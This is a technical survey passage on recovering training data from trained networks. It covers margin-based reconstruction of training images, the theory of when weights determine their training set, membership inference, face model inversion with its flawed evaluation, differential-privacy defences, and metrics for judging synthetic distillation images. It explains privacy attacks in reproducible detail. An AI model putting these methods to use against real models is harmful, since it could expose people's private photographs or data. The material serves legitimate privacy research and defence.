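| Texts | Active reconstruction | Continuations without extra training | Best loss-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 60.6 | 54.3 | 50.6 |
| Books | 78.4 | 73.6 | 63.3 |
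| Scientific papers | 92.4 | 81.5 | 71.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 85.9 | 72.7 | 78.3 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 70.5 | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Chatbot conversations | 65.6 | 56.9 | 66.2 |

The extra training helps in every row. Using reinforcement learning matters, because ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates made detection on AIME worse as the fine-tuning continued.

The highest scores may partly reflect the age of the texts. For the books, scientific papers and AIME problems, the unseen texts are newer than the training texts, so a method can score higher by detecting differences between older and newer material. The Wikipedia test reduces such differences, and the score there is only 60.6. The Olympiad problems were split at random, which removes these differences entirely. Active reconstruction does no better on those problems than subtracting a reference model's loss from the target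 model's loss, which takes far less computation if a suitable reference model is available. A score of 70 is also too low to establish that a model was trained on a particular text.

Yin, Morris and colleagues also applied the method to distillation. They trained a student on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and tested whether they could distinguish those texts from another teacher's answers to the same questions. The score was 98.4, compared with 90.4 without the extra training. Since all the training texts came from one teacher and all the unseen ones from another, the test may mainly detect the teacher's style. If so, it could show which teacher a student had copied, but not which texts it had learned from.

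## Whether real training examples can be recovered

An image can be typical of a class without closely resembling any training photograph. A search for images that a classifier scores highly as "cat" tends to combine features of many cats, and even DeepInversion's realistic images need not match a particular training photograph. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues observe in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) that this kind of inversion rarely produces an exact training example. They developed a different search that sometimes does, at least for small networks trained for a very long time.

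In a toy test, Haim and colleagues placed 20 points on a circle, gave them alternating labels and trained a three-layer network to separate the two classes. Ordinary inversion, which searches for inputs that produce the highest and lowest outputs, found seven of the points, while their new method found all 20, with some noise. On photographs and handwritten digits, ordinary inversion gave only blurred or noisy images typical of each class.

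### What long training does to the weights

The method applies to a classifier with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The network with weights $\theta$ outputs one number, $\Phi(\theta; x)$, whose sign gives the predicted class. The product $q = y\,\Phi(\theta; x)$ is therefore positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the image gets further from the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss for one image is $\log(1 + e^{-q})$, and a training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

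$$\eta \sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{q_i}}\; y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

The fraction is close to $e^{-q_i}$ once $q_i$ is large. If two images have $q = 10$ and $q = 12$, the first has about 7 times as much influence on the step as the second. The loss never reaches zero, so training continues to enlarge the weights. When both outputs have doubled, to 20 and 24, the first image has about 55 times as much influence. This ratio keeps growing, so in the long run only the images nearest the boundary have a meaningful influence on the weights.

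If the weights keep growing but their direction settles, the training steps must point in the same direction as the weights. The weights are therefore proportional to a sum, with positive coefficients, of gradients at the images nearest the boundary. This argument is informal, but Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved a precise version. It requires a homogeneous network, one where multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. ReLU networks qualify if they have no shortcut connections and no biases after the first layer. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps and a network that eventually classifies every training image correctly.

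Under these assumptions, the direction of the weights approaches a solution, in a limited sense, of the maximum-margin problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

The limited sense is that the weights satisfy the four Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. An optimal solution of such a problem normally satisfies them, but some worse solutions do too. Each training example gets a coefficient $\lambda_i$, called its multiplier.

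| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ | The weights are a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples |
| Primal feasibility | $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1$ | Every example is on the correct side, with an output of at least 1 in size |
| Dual feasibility | $\lambda_i \ge 0$ | No example counts negatively |
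| Complementary slackness | $\lambda_i = 0$ unless $y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) = 1$ | Only examples exactly on the margin count |

A linear classifier, $\Phi = w \cdot x$, is a simple case because its gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$. Suppose the examples labelled 1 are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3), and the only example labelled −1 is (−2, −3). The solution is $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, which gives outputs of 1, 1, 3 and −2.5. The first two examples are on the margin and each has a multiplier of 0.25, so $w$ = 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2). The other two have multipliers of zero and can't be recovered from $w$, because moving them slightly would not change $w$.

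### Searching for the examples

Someone with the finished network knows $\theta$ and can compute the gradient at any input. What remains unknown in the stationarity condition is the examples and their multipliers. Haim and colleagues start from random noise and adjust $m$ candidate images, together with their multipliers, to minimise

$$\Big\| \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\|^2 + a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(-\lambda_i, 0) + b\,R(x)$$

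The second term penalises negative multipliers, and $R$ penalises pixels outside the valid range. The search leaves out the other two conditions because they assume a margin of 1, while a real network's weights have grown by an unknown factor, so its margin is some other number. The size of the training set is also unknown, so the search uses at least twice as many candidates as the largest plausible number of examples and assigns each of the two labels to half of them. Surplus candidates do no harm, since they can have multipliers of zero or duplicate other candidates.

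For the main experiments, Haim and colleagues trained one network to separate odd from even MNIST digits and another to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on only 500 images. The first layer started with unusually small weights, and training ran for a million epochs, using all 500 images at every step. The networks correctly classified 88.0% of the MNIST test images and 77.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

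The best 45 reconstructions from each network look like slightly noisy copies of training images. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions correspond to images on the margin. The first layer's weights have the same shape as an image and can be viewed directly, but no more than three or four of them resemble training images.

An attacker would get less than these pictures suggest. Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates for 500 images, and used the real training set to find the best matches. Many of the candidates were noise. Someone without the training set would have to decide by eye which pictures were real, and might mistake a plausible but false one for a training image.

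### More classes and weight decay

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the method to networks with many classes. The margin is now the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of each other class. In principle every image has one multiplier for each wrong class, but a search with all these multipliers failed. Buzaglo and colleagues kept only the closest wrong class. If $z_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, each candidate then has a single margin,

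$$q_i = z_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{k \neq y_i} z_k(x_i)$$

and the search minimises $\| \theta - \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta q_i \|^2$, with the same penalties as before.

With ten classes and 1,000 candidates, using one multiplier per candidate instead of one for each of its nine wrong classes reduces the number of multipliers from 9,000 to 1,000. This loses little, because an image usually has only one closest wrong class and the multipliers for the rest are zero.

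A reconstruction was counted as good if it scored at least 0.4 for structural similarity to a training image, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. A ten-class network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images gave 101 good reconstructions, compared with 40 for a two-class network. More classes mean more decision boundaries, which probably puts more images on a margin. The scoring also used the training set to find several candidates close to each real image and average them, which made the pictures clearer.

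Buzaglo and colleagues also found an easier route to the stationarity condition. Weight decay, a common training method, adds a penalty $\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. When training has converged, the gradient of the total is zero, so for a network with one output

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi}\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

This is again a weighted sum of gradients, but it holds for any differentiable loss and doesn't depend on the slow convergence towards a maximum margin. An image's coefficient is large when the loss on it is still steep, which fits the finding that images with a higher loss are easier to recover. With weight decay, the method worked without the unusually small starting weights. It also worked on a small convolutional network, where Haim and colleagues' search had failed.

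The largest training set in these experiments had 5,000 images, and the search recovered some of them at lower quality. When the training set had 500 images in two classes, the search recovered at most 8% of them, even from the larger networks. None of the networks had shortcut connections, and none was trained on randomly altered copies of its images, as most practical classifiers are.

### Many training sets fit the same weights

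Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search finds real examples, since the equation may have more than one solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that it often has infinitely many.

The linear example above shows that different training sets can give the same weights. The weights (0.5, 0.5) came from the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the single point (1, 1) with a multiplier of 0.5 gives the same weights and also lies on the margin. So do the points (3, −1) and (−1, 3) with multipliers of 0.25. Refael and colleagues showed that points can be merged and split in similar ways in ReLU networks.

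Take a two-layer network,

$$\Phi(\theta; x) = \sum_j v_j \,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Let $s_j$ be 1 if hidden unit $j$ is on for input $x$ and 0 if it is off. The list of all the $s_j$ is the activation pattern. Away from the points where units switch, the gradient has three kinds of entry:

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial v_j} = s_j (w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_j} = s_j v_j\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial b_j} = s_j v_j$$

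For all inputs $x$ that share an activation pattern, the gradient is $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x) = A x + c$, with the same $A$ and $c$.

Now replace a training example $x_1$, which has multiplier $\lambda_1 > 0$, with two new points on either side of it:

$$z_1 = x_1 + \alpha \nu, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - \beta \nu$$

Here $\nu$ is any direction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive distances small enough that both points keep the pattern and the class of $x_1$. Give the new points the multipliers

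$$\mu_1 = \frac{\beta \lambda_1}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \mu_2 = \frac{\alpha \lambda_1}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Both are positive, and they add up to $\lambda_1$. The terms in $\nu$ cancel in the weighted sum of the points, so $\mu_1 z_1 + \mu_2 z_2 = \lambda_1 x_1$. It follows that

$$\mu_1 (A z_1 + c) + \mu_2 (A z_2 + c) = A (\lambda_1 x_1) + \lambda_1 c = \lambda_1 (A x_1 + c)$$

Together, the two new points make the same contribution to the weights as the original, which proves the splitting lemma. For instance, an example at (1, 2) with multiplier 0.6 can split into (1, 3) with multiplier 0.4 and (1, 0) with multiplier 0.2, provided no hidden unit switches on or off between them.

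That proviso usually limits how far the points can move, but not in every direction. Stationarity makes each $w_j$ a weighted sum of training inputs. If $\nu$ is perpendicular to all of these inputs, then $w_j \cdot \nu = 0$ for every unit, so moving points along $\nu$ doesn't change any hidden unit or the output. The points stay on the margin however far they move. Refael and colleagues conclude that if the training examples don't span the input space, some sets of points satisfy the equation exactly but lie arbitrarily far from the real training set.

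Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than pixel values. Haim and colleagues' 500 CIFAR-10 images leave at least 2,572 of the 3,072 dimensions free. The theorem covers two-layer networks and theirs had three layers, but the same reasoning applies because an image affects the later layers only through the first. The limit on pixel values stops the points from moving arbitrarily far but still allows considerable changes. This freedom may account for some of the noise in their reconstructions.

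Symmetry adds further solutions, because if a network is designed to give an image and its mirror image the same output, either one fits the equation equally well. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, found that the search then drifts towards the average of the two.

### What happens with a weaker prior

The existence of false solutions doesn't prove that a search will find them. Refael and colleagues tested this by varying what the attacker knows about the range of the data. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin, and started the search at various distances. The final losses were all between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. None of the runs reached zero loss, where the lemmas apply exactly,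 but the result does show that an attacker cannot tell a good reconstruction from a bad one by its loss.

They then repeated Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a constant added to every pixel and no penalty on pixel values. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions vaguely resembled a few training images, and many looked like averages of several, as expected from merging. After a shift of 5, the method failed completely. Elbaz and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, but by adding an assumption about the images rather than removing one. They used a convolutional network to produce the candidates, which favours natural-looking images. On a mirror-symmetric network trained on 50 digits, this reduced the average dissimilarity from 0.464 to 0.285.

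Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes reconstruction harder, because points can split further as the network gets closer to satisfying the conditions. Haim and colleagues had found that more training improved their reconstructions. Both can be true, because longer training makes the equation more accurate for real examples as well as false ones, and a search that starts with the right pixel range may still end near the real ones.

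The equation is much more reliable when the images are already known. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) use it for membership inference in *ImpMIA*. They compute the gradient at every image in a pool of candidates and solve only for the multipliers, expecting larger ones for the images used in training. This problem is linear and has at most one solution if the gradients are linearly independent. The pool must contain at least part of the training set, but the method is competitive even when only a tenth of the set is included.

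### A law based on the number of parameters

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about privacy in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*. They argue that the entire training set becomes recoverable once the number of parameters $p$ greatly exceeds $dn$, the input dimension times the number of examples. Intuitively, $n$ examples contain $dn$ unknown numbers, and each parameter provides one equation. Fitting the labels takes only about $n$ parameters.

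Their proofs concern the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initial values:

$$f(x) = \varphi(x) \cdot \theta, \qquad \varphi(x) = \phi(V x)$$

The matrix $V$ is random, $\phi$ is a smooth non-linear function, and training changes only $\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at zero, gradient descent on the squared error makes it a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors $\varphi(x_i)$. The attacker therefore looks for $n$ inputs whose feature vectors have a weighted sum equal to $\theta$.

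Iurada and colleagues prove something narrower than the law. Their first theorem shows that every candidate is close to some training example, provided that $p$ is much larger than $dn$ and that combinations of the candidates' feature vectors can produce the feature vector of every training example. The second theorem rules out duplicates, so that the candidates cover the whole training set, but only when that set has two examples. Both theorems start from the space spanned by all the training feature vectors, whereas a real attacker has only one vector in that space, $\theta$. They leave open whether every perfect fit to $\theta$ is the true training set and whether gradient descent will find a perfect fit.

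Beyond the theorems, the evidence comes from experiments. For a random features model trained on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, the reconstruction error fell sharply when $p$ reached about $dn$. With ten times that many parameters, all 100 reconstructions looked like the originals. In some runs with ReLU units, some images were reconstructed as negatives, because the odd-order terms needed to determine the sign are missing. Fully trained two-layer networks and small ResNets showed a similar threshold when only the last layer's parameters were counted. For those networks, the attacker also needs the last layer's initial weights, which developers rarely publish.

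Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 4.07 million parameters: 3,072 × 1,000 weights in the first layer, 1,000 × 1,000 in the second, 1,000 in the last, and 1,000 biases. That is more than the 1.54 million values (3,072 × 500) in its 500 training images.

| Network and training set | Parameters, $p$ | Input values, $dn$ | $p/dn$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues, 500 MNIST digits | 1.8 million | 0.39 million | 4.6 |
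| Haim and colleagues, 500 CIFAR-10 images | 4.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.7 |
| Buzaglo and colleagues, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 131 million | 15 million | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50, 1.28 million ImageNet images | 26 million | 190 billion | 0.00013 |

The small networks are all above the threshold, and ResNet-50 is below it by a factor of about 7,500. A result from Buzaglo and colleagues closely matches this threshold. They could recover all of a ten-image training set from a two-class network with more than ten units per hidden layer. With ten units, such a network has about 30,800 parameters, and ten CIFAR-10 images have 30,720 values.

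The ratio isn't the only thing that matters, though, since the network trained on 5,000 images has the highest ratio in the table but gave worse reconstructions than smaller ones. The margin method also uses gradients for all the layers and can recover only margin examples, so the law does not strictly apply to it. If we counted only the last layer's parameters, as Iurada and colleagues do for trained networks, Haim and colleagues' network would have 1,000.

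For ResNet-50, a simpler argument is based on storage. At four bytes per parameter, the network takes up about 100 megabytes. The ImageNet photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels and one byte per value, take up about 193 gigabytes. Even compressed to a tenth of that size, they would not all fit in the network. Iurada and colleagues suspect for similar reasons that recovering a complete dataset is impossible when $p$ is far below $dn$. This does not protect individual photographs, because the network's storage could hold about 680 uncompressed images of this size, and networks tend to memorise unusual examples.

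### Whether the two results conflict

One result is that infinitely many training sets fit the weights, and the other is that only the real one does. Their assumptions differ most importantly in the first layer. In Refael and colleagues' setting, training has turned every first-layer weight vector into a combination of training inputs, so changing an input in a direction orthogonal to all the training inputs does not affect the network's output. Random features respond to changes in every direction. With the 3.07 million ReLU features used for the 100 frogs and trucks, changing an image's direction in pixel space by only a tenth of a degree would switch about 1,700 of them on or off, which leaves hardly any room to split a point within one activation pattern.

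Iurada and colleagues also assume that every input has the same known length, so all the examples lie on a sphere. This strong prior rules out splitting one example into two, because a point on a sphere never lies on a straight line between two other points of the sphere. It also rules out merging two different examples, because the merged point would lie inside the sphere. Length alone isn't enough, however. Iurada and colleagues show that if $\phi$ is linear, rescaled sums of training examples fit just as well as the examples themselves.

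*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much non-linearity the margin method needs, using two-layer networks whose hidden units compute $(w_j \cdot x)^k$. With $k = 1$, the stationarity condition depends on the examples only through the sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, which is why the points in the linear example were interchangeable. With $k = 2$, it depends only on the matrix $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i x_i^\top$, which many different sets of examples share. For $k \geq 3$, the corresponding sum determines the margin examples if they are linearly independent and have length 1, and if the first-layer weights satisfy a further condition.

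That last condition requires at least as many hidden units as there are products of $k - 1$ input values. For $k = 3$ and a CIFAR-10 image, this is 3,072 × 3,073 / 2, or about 4.7 million units. The first-layer weights must also span the whole input space. Since they are combinations of margin examples, those examples must span it too. Refael and colleagues' theorem excludes this case, so the two theorems never apply to the same network. Shen and colleagues also found that splitting a candidate in two can help a stalled search reduce the loss further.

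An attacker can avoid many of the false solutions by searching only among combinations of the training inputs. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) identify this restricted space from the change in the first layer's weights during training. Each update to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of training inputs, so without weight decay the total change is also a weighted sum of those inputs. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces the number of unknown values from 307,200 to 10,000. On synthetic data, the restricted search succeeded with networks about half as wide as the full search needed. The method requires both the initial and final weights.

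Tansley and colleagues also fill part of the gap in the parameter-count law. For random features with a bounded non-linear function, they prove that if the network is wide enough, then with high probability any set of candidates that fits $\theta$ perfectly includes one near every training example. The reconstruction starts from the weights alone, not from the space of all the feature vectors. If the examples lie in a space of $r$ dimensions, the required width depends on $r$ instead of $d$. But the width also grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of examples, so the theorem doesn't establish the threshold at $dn$. The theorem also assumes that the search finds a perfect fit.

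According to these results, the weights of a sufficiently large network can determine its training examples, given enough constraints on what those examples look like. None of the results proves this for a fully trained ReLU network, or for a practical classifier such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has far too few parameters for recovery of the whole training set.

The training algorithm also affects how well images can be recovered. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) adapted the margin method to Adam and to Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. With 500 training images, reconstructions were usually clearest from networks trained with Muon, coarser with plain gradient descent and mostly unrecognisable with Adam. The order of Muon and gradient descent varied with the architecture and the amount of data. In theory, Adam leads to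 a margin problem that measures the weights by their largest entry. In typical cases, the resulting condition gives at most one equation per margin example, far too few to determine thousands of pixel values.

### Adding a generator trained on public faces

Most privacy research on model inversion has a different aim, which is to produce a recognisable picture of a person from a face classifier. Since about 2020, such attacks have usually relied on a generator $G$ trained on public photographs of other people. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give their general form:

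$$\min_{w} \; -\log p_y\big(G(w)\big) + \lambda\, R(w)$$

The search adjusts the generator's input $w$, not the pixels, until the classifier assigns the image to person $y$. The penalty $R$ keeps the result close to ordinary faces. Because the generator supplies the skin, eyes and hair, the output looks like a photograph of a face almost regardless of how much information came from the classifier. A sharp picture is therefore not evidence of a leak unless the face resembles person $y$.

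Fredrikson and colleagues tested their reconstructed faces by asking people to pick the target out of a line-up. Later studies mostly use a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, and count an attack as successful if this classifier also identifies the generated face as the target. By this measure, recent attacks succeed more than 90% of the time. Ho and colleagues argue that the measure is unreliable because a pattern that fools one classifier often fools another trained for the same task. They collected generated faces that did not look like their targets and checked how often the second classifier still identified them as those targets. For comparison, they paired photographs of unrelated people with random targets and ran the same check.

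| Private photographs | Judge | Generated faces wrongly accepted | Unrelated photographs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| CelebA | FaceNet | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The judges accepted most of the failed images, but the test included only images already known to be failures, so it does not show that 89% of all reported successes are false. The comparison also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a judge choosing among many people will rarely match a random photograph to a random name, while a failed reconstruction may have the target's hair colour or face shape without being recognisable. Still, the usual score clearly counts as successes many faces that would not identify anyone.

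Ho and colleagues propose using a multimodal language model as the judge, since it was not trained on the same classification task. They reassessed 27 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset this way and found high false-positive rates in all of them. Even a correct likeness would not be a copy of a training photograph, although it could harm the person just as much.

### Defences

Several defences change how the classifier learns, so that its outputs or internal features depend less on the details of each image. One penalises the statistical dependence between images and outputs, and another applies a similar penalty to the internal features while preserving information about the label. A third trains only part of the network on the private data. Researchers have generally tested these defences with the same kind of judge that Ho and colleagues criticise, so the reported reductions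 in attack success are also uncertain.

Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training images by a secret amount, which defeated the margin method in their tests. They acknowledge that an attacker might work out the shift from the network. The shift is also hard to keep secret if other people need to use the weights, because they must either apply it to their own images or receive a network that already includes it. Training with Adam is a simple precaution, but Habani and colleagues don't guarantee that it would stop a better attack.

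Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. If two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, then for every set $S$ of possible trained networks, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, including a photograph can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. The usual method is to limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise at every training step, which generally reduces accuracy somewhat. The guarantee holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented. Iurada and colleagues cite a proof that it can make reconstruction impossible.

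However, the guarantee applies to each record, and a person may have several. Fredrikson and colleagues' face classifier used seven photographs of each person. With $\varepsilon = 1$ for each photograph, the bound for all seven is $e^7$, or about 1,100, which is hardly any protection. A guarantee for each person would be much stronger, but a network that learned almost nothing about any individual could not recognise faces. This conflict doesn't arise for a class such as "banana", because the network can learn what bananas look like without depending on any single photograph. Differential privacy can therefore protect the training examples and still leave enough class information for data-free distillation.

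## Judging the images and the student

Training a student on poor synthetic images wastes time, so it is worth testing the images first. Some of the usual tests require real data, and none reliably predicts how well a student will perform.

### Whether other networks recognise the images

The easiest test is to run the images through other classifiers trained for the same task. The full results for the images that Yin and colleagues made from a ResNet-50 were as follows.

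| Classifier | DeepDream images recognised | DeepInversion images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28.0% | 94.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 27.6% | 92.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13.9% | 90.9% |
| VGG-11 | 6.7% | 80.1% |

The ResNet-50 teacher classified every image in both sets as intended, so its predictions can't separate good images from bad ones. It is best to also test the images on a classifier with a very different design, since models similar to the teacher may share its quirks.

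A high score can also mean that the images are too easy. ResNet-18 correctly classifies 94.4% of the DeepInversion images but 69.8% of ImageNet's real test photographs. Real photographs include clutter, odd angles and half-hidden objects, which tend to be missing from images optimized for confident classification. The score also doesn't measure variety, so a set with one good image per class, copied a thousand times, would still score well.

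Images can train a student well without looking realistic to people. Yin and colleagues call DAFL's images unrecognisable, but those images trained a slightly better CIFAR-10 student than DeepInversion's far more realistic ones.

### Whether the images cover the data

The Inception Score rewards images that a classifier is sure about and that together span many classes. Let $p(\hat{x})$ be the probabilities that Inception, an ImageNet classifier, gives for a synthetic image, and $\bar{p}$ their average over the whole set. The score is

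$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big( \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{x}), \bar{p}\big) \Big)$$

The Inception Score runs from 1 to the number of classes. With two classes, a set of images scores 1.44 if the classifier assigns probabilities (0.9, 0.1) to half of them and (0.1, 0.9) to the other half, and 1 if it assigns (0.9, 0.1) to all of them. On ImageNet, DeepDream's images scored 6.2, DeepInversion's 60.6 and BigGAN's 178.0.

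The Inception Score involves no real images, and one perfect image per class would earn the maximum. It also did not predict that DeepInversion's images would train a better student than BigGAN's. Computing the score with the teacher in place of Inception is particularly unwise. The score's logarithm equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. DAFL trains its generator on losses that raise the first term and lower the second, so a high score would mostly confirm that the training had worked.

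The Fréchet distance does compare synthetic images with real ones. It takes the features of both sets from some layer of a network and treats each set as a normal distribution, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_s$:

$$\|\mu_r - \mu_s\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single feature, the distance is $(\mu_r - \mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_s)^2$. If the feature has the same mean in real and synthetic images, but a standard deviation of 2 in the real ones and 0.5 in the synthetic ones, the distance is 2.25.

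He and colleagues computed the distance on the teacher's features, using CIFAR-100 and a ConvNeXt teacher. The distance was 1.91 for UniDFKD's images and 7.20 for NAYER's, and the small vision transformers trained on them reached 73.15% and 34.46% accuracy, respectively. In their block-by-block test of stored statistics, the distance also fell steadily as the students improved.

Unrealistic images and images that are too alike both raise the distance, so a high value could mean either. The distance is also unaffected by any flaw that doesn't change the teacher's features. A method that matches the teacher's deep statistics lowers the distance almost directly, so it should score well even if its images are otherwise poor. Distances computed with different teachers aren't comparable, because their features have different scales.

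Precision, recall and coverage measure realism and variety separately. All three use a ball around each image in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set.

- Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall inside at least one real image's ball.
- Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one synthetic image's ball.
- Coverage is the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one synthetic image.

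Suppose there is one feature, $k$ is 1, the real images lie at 0, 1, 3 and 10, and the synthetic ones lie at 6, 7 and 8. The real image at 10 is an outlier, so its ball stretches from 3 to 17 and contains all three synthetic images. Precision is therefore 100%, although no synthetic image is close to a real one. Recall is 0% and coverage is 25%.

Recall has the opposite weakness. Suppose a fourth synthetic image lies at −20. It is clearly wrong, but its nearest synthetic neighbour is 26 away, so its ball includes the real images at 0, 1 and 3. Recall rises to 75%, while coverage stays at 25%. Coverage is the safest of the three for spotting mode collapse, but it counts a real image as covered if just one synthetic image is close enough, and it ignores bad synthetic images elsewhere.

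He and colleagues report that UniDFKD beat NAYER on all three. They also used the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different images in a set. A set of 100 copies of one image scores 1, and a set of 100 images with nothing in common scores 100. The average gap between the scores of a class's real and synthetic images was 0.67 for UniDFKD and 1.17 for NAYER.

Without real images, the available checks are other classifiers, the Inception and Vendi scores, and a count of the images the teacher assigns to each class.

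### What the images show about the teacher

DeepInversion's images keep the details that identify an object, such as a bear's head or the markings on a bird, and simplify the rest, so grass becomes plain green and the ocean plain blue. Yin and colleagues suggest that the teacher retains only what helps it classify. They also suggest that the searches may lead to similar results because they all began from the same kind of noise. The style of the images changed with the search settings too, so anyone studying a teacher this way should repeat the search with other settings and trust only the features that persist.

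Without priors or stored statistics, the images look very different. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs to which a classifier gives a class more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%. To measure how many directions the samples vary in, they used the participation ratio,

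$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the samples' principal axes. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give $d = 2$, for example. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The samples looked like noise.

The ratio is high partly because the starting noise already varies in every direction. But the searches could end so close to where they started only because almost every image has inputs near it that the classifier accepts with confidence. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this causes adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. In a simplified model, each dimension that the accepted set lacks adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image.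 A 10-dimensional set would then be at a squared distance of about 510, nearly as far as two random images are from each other.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those that better withstood adversarial changes had lower ratios. Recognisable samples appeared only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. The best of these produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with ratios between 80 and 140. A moderately robust network, which resisted attack on 43% of test images, produced only noise.

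A realistic synthetic image is therefore one of a vast number of inputs that the teacher would assign to the same class, and the priors and stored statistics largely determined which one inversion produced. A synthetic bear with realistic fur shows that such fur is enough for the teacher to output "bear", but not that it is necessary.

Inverting a network layer by layer can show which details of a photograph survive at each layer. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained an inverse network for each stage of several vision transformers, then chained these together to turn a stage's output back into a picture. With four equal stages, this needs 40% of the parameters of four separate networks that each reconstruct the pixels from one stage's output.

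Reconstructions from later stages of DETR, a transformer that locates objects, lost detail and drifted towards typical shapes and colours, while those from a standard vision transformer kept fine detail and the original colours at every stage. So a plain background in a class-typical image doesn't prove that the teacher discards backgrounds. Pixel error was a poor guide to what survived. From DETR's decoder onwards, reconstructions had a higher error than the greyish blank made by averaging the whole dataset, although objects were still visible in them. The inverse networks that produce the reconstructions learn from real images, so someone without data can't use this method, and the networks may also fill in details that the stage has lost.

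### Where real data enter "data-free" results

Papers that train students without the teacher's data often use real data elsewhere.

| Use of real data | Examples | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings by student accuracy | Yin and colleagues, for DeepInversion; He and colleagues, for the methods they compare with | Choose them on another teacher whose data are available |
| Reporting the best epoch on real test images | Mukherjee and colleagues; He and colleagues | Fix the number of epochs in advance |
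| Taking pixel limits from the dataset's mean and standard deviation | Yin and colleagues | Use the plain range from 0 to 1 if the teacher tolerates it |
| Using a pretrained text encoder | NAYER; He and colleagues | Start the generator from random vectors |
| Starting from a student pretrained on photographs | Hu and colleagues; Heo and Choi | Start from random weights |

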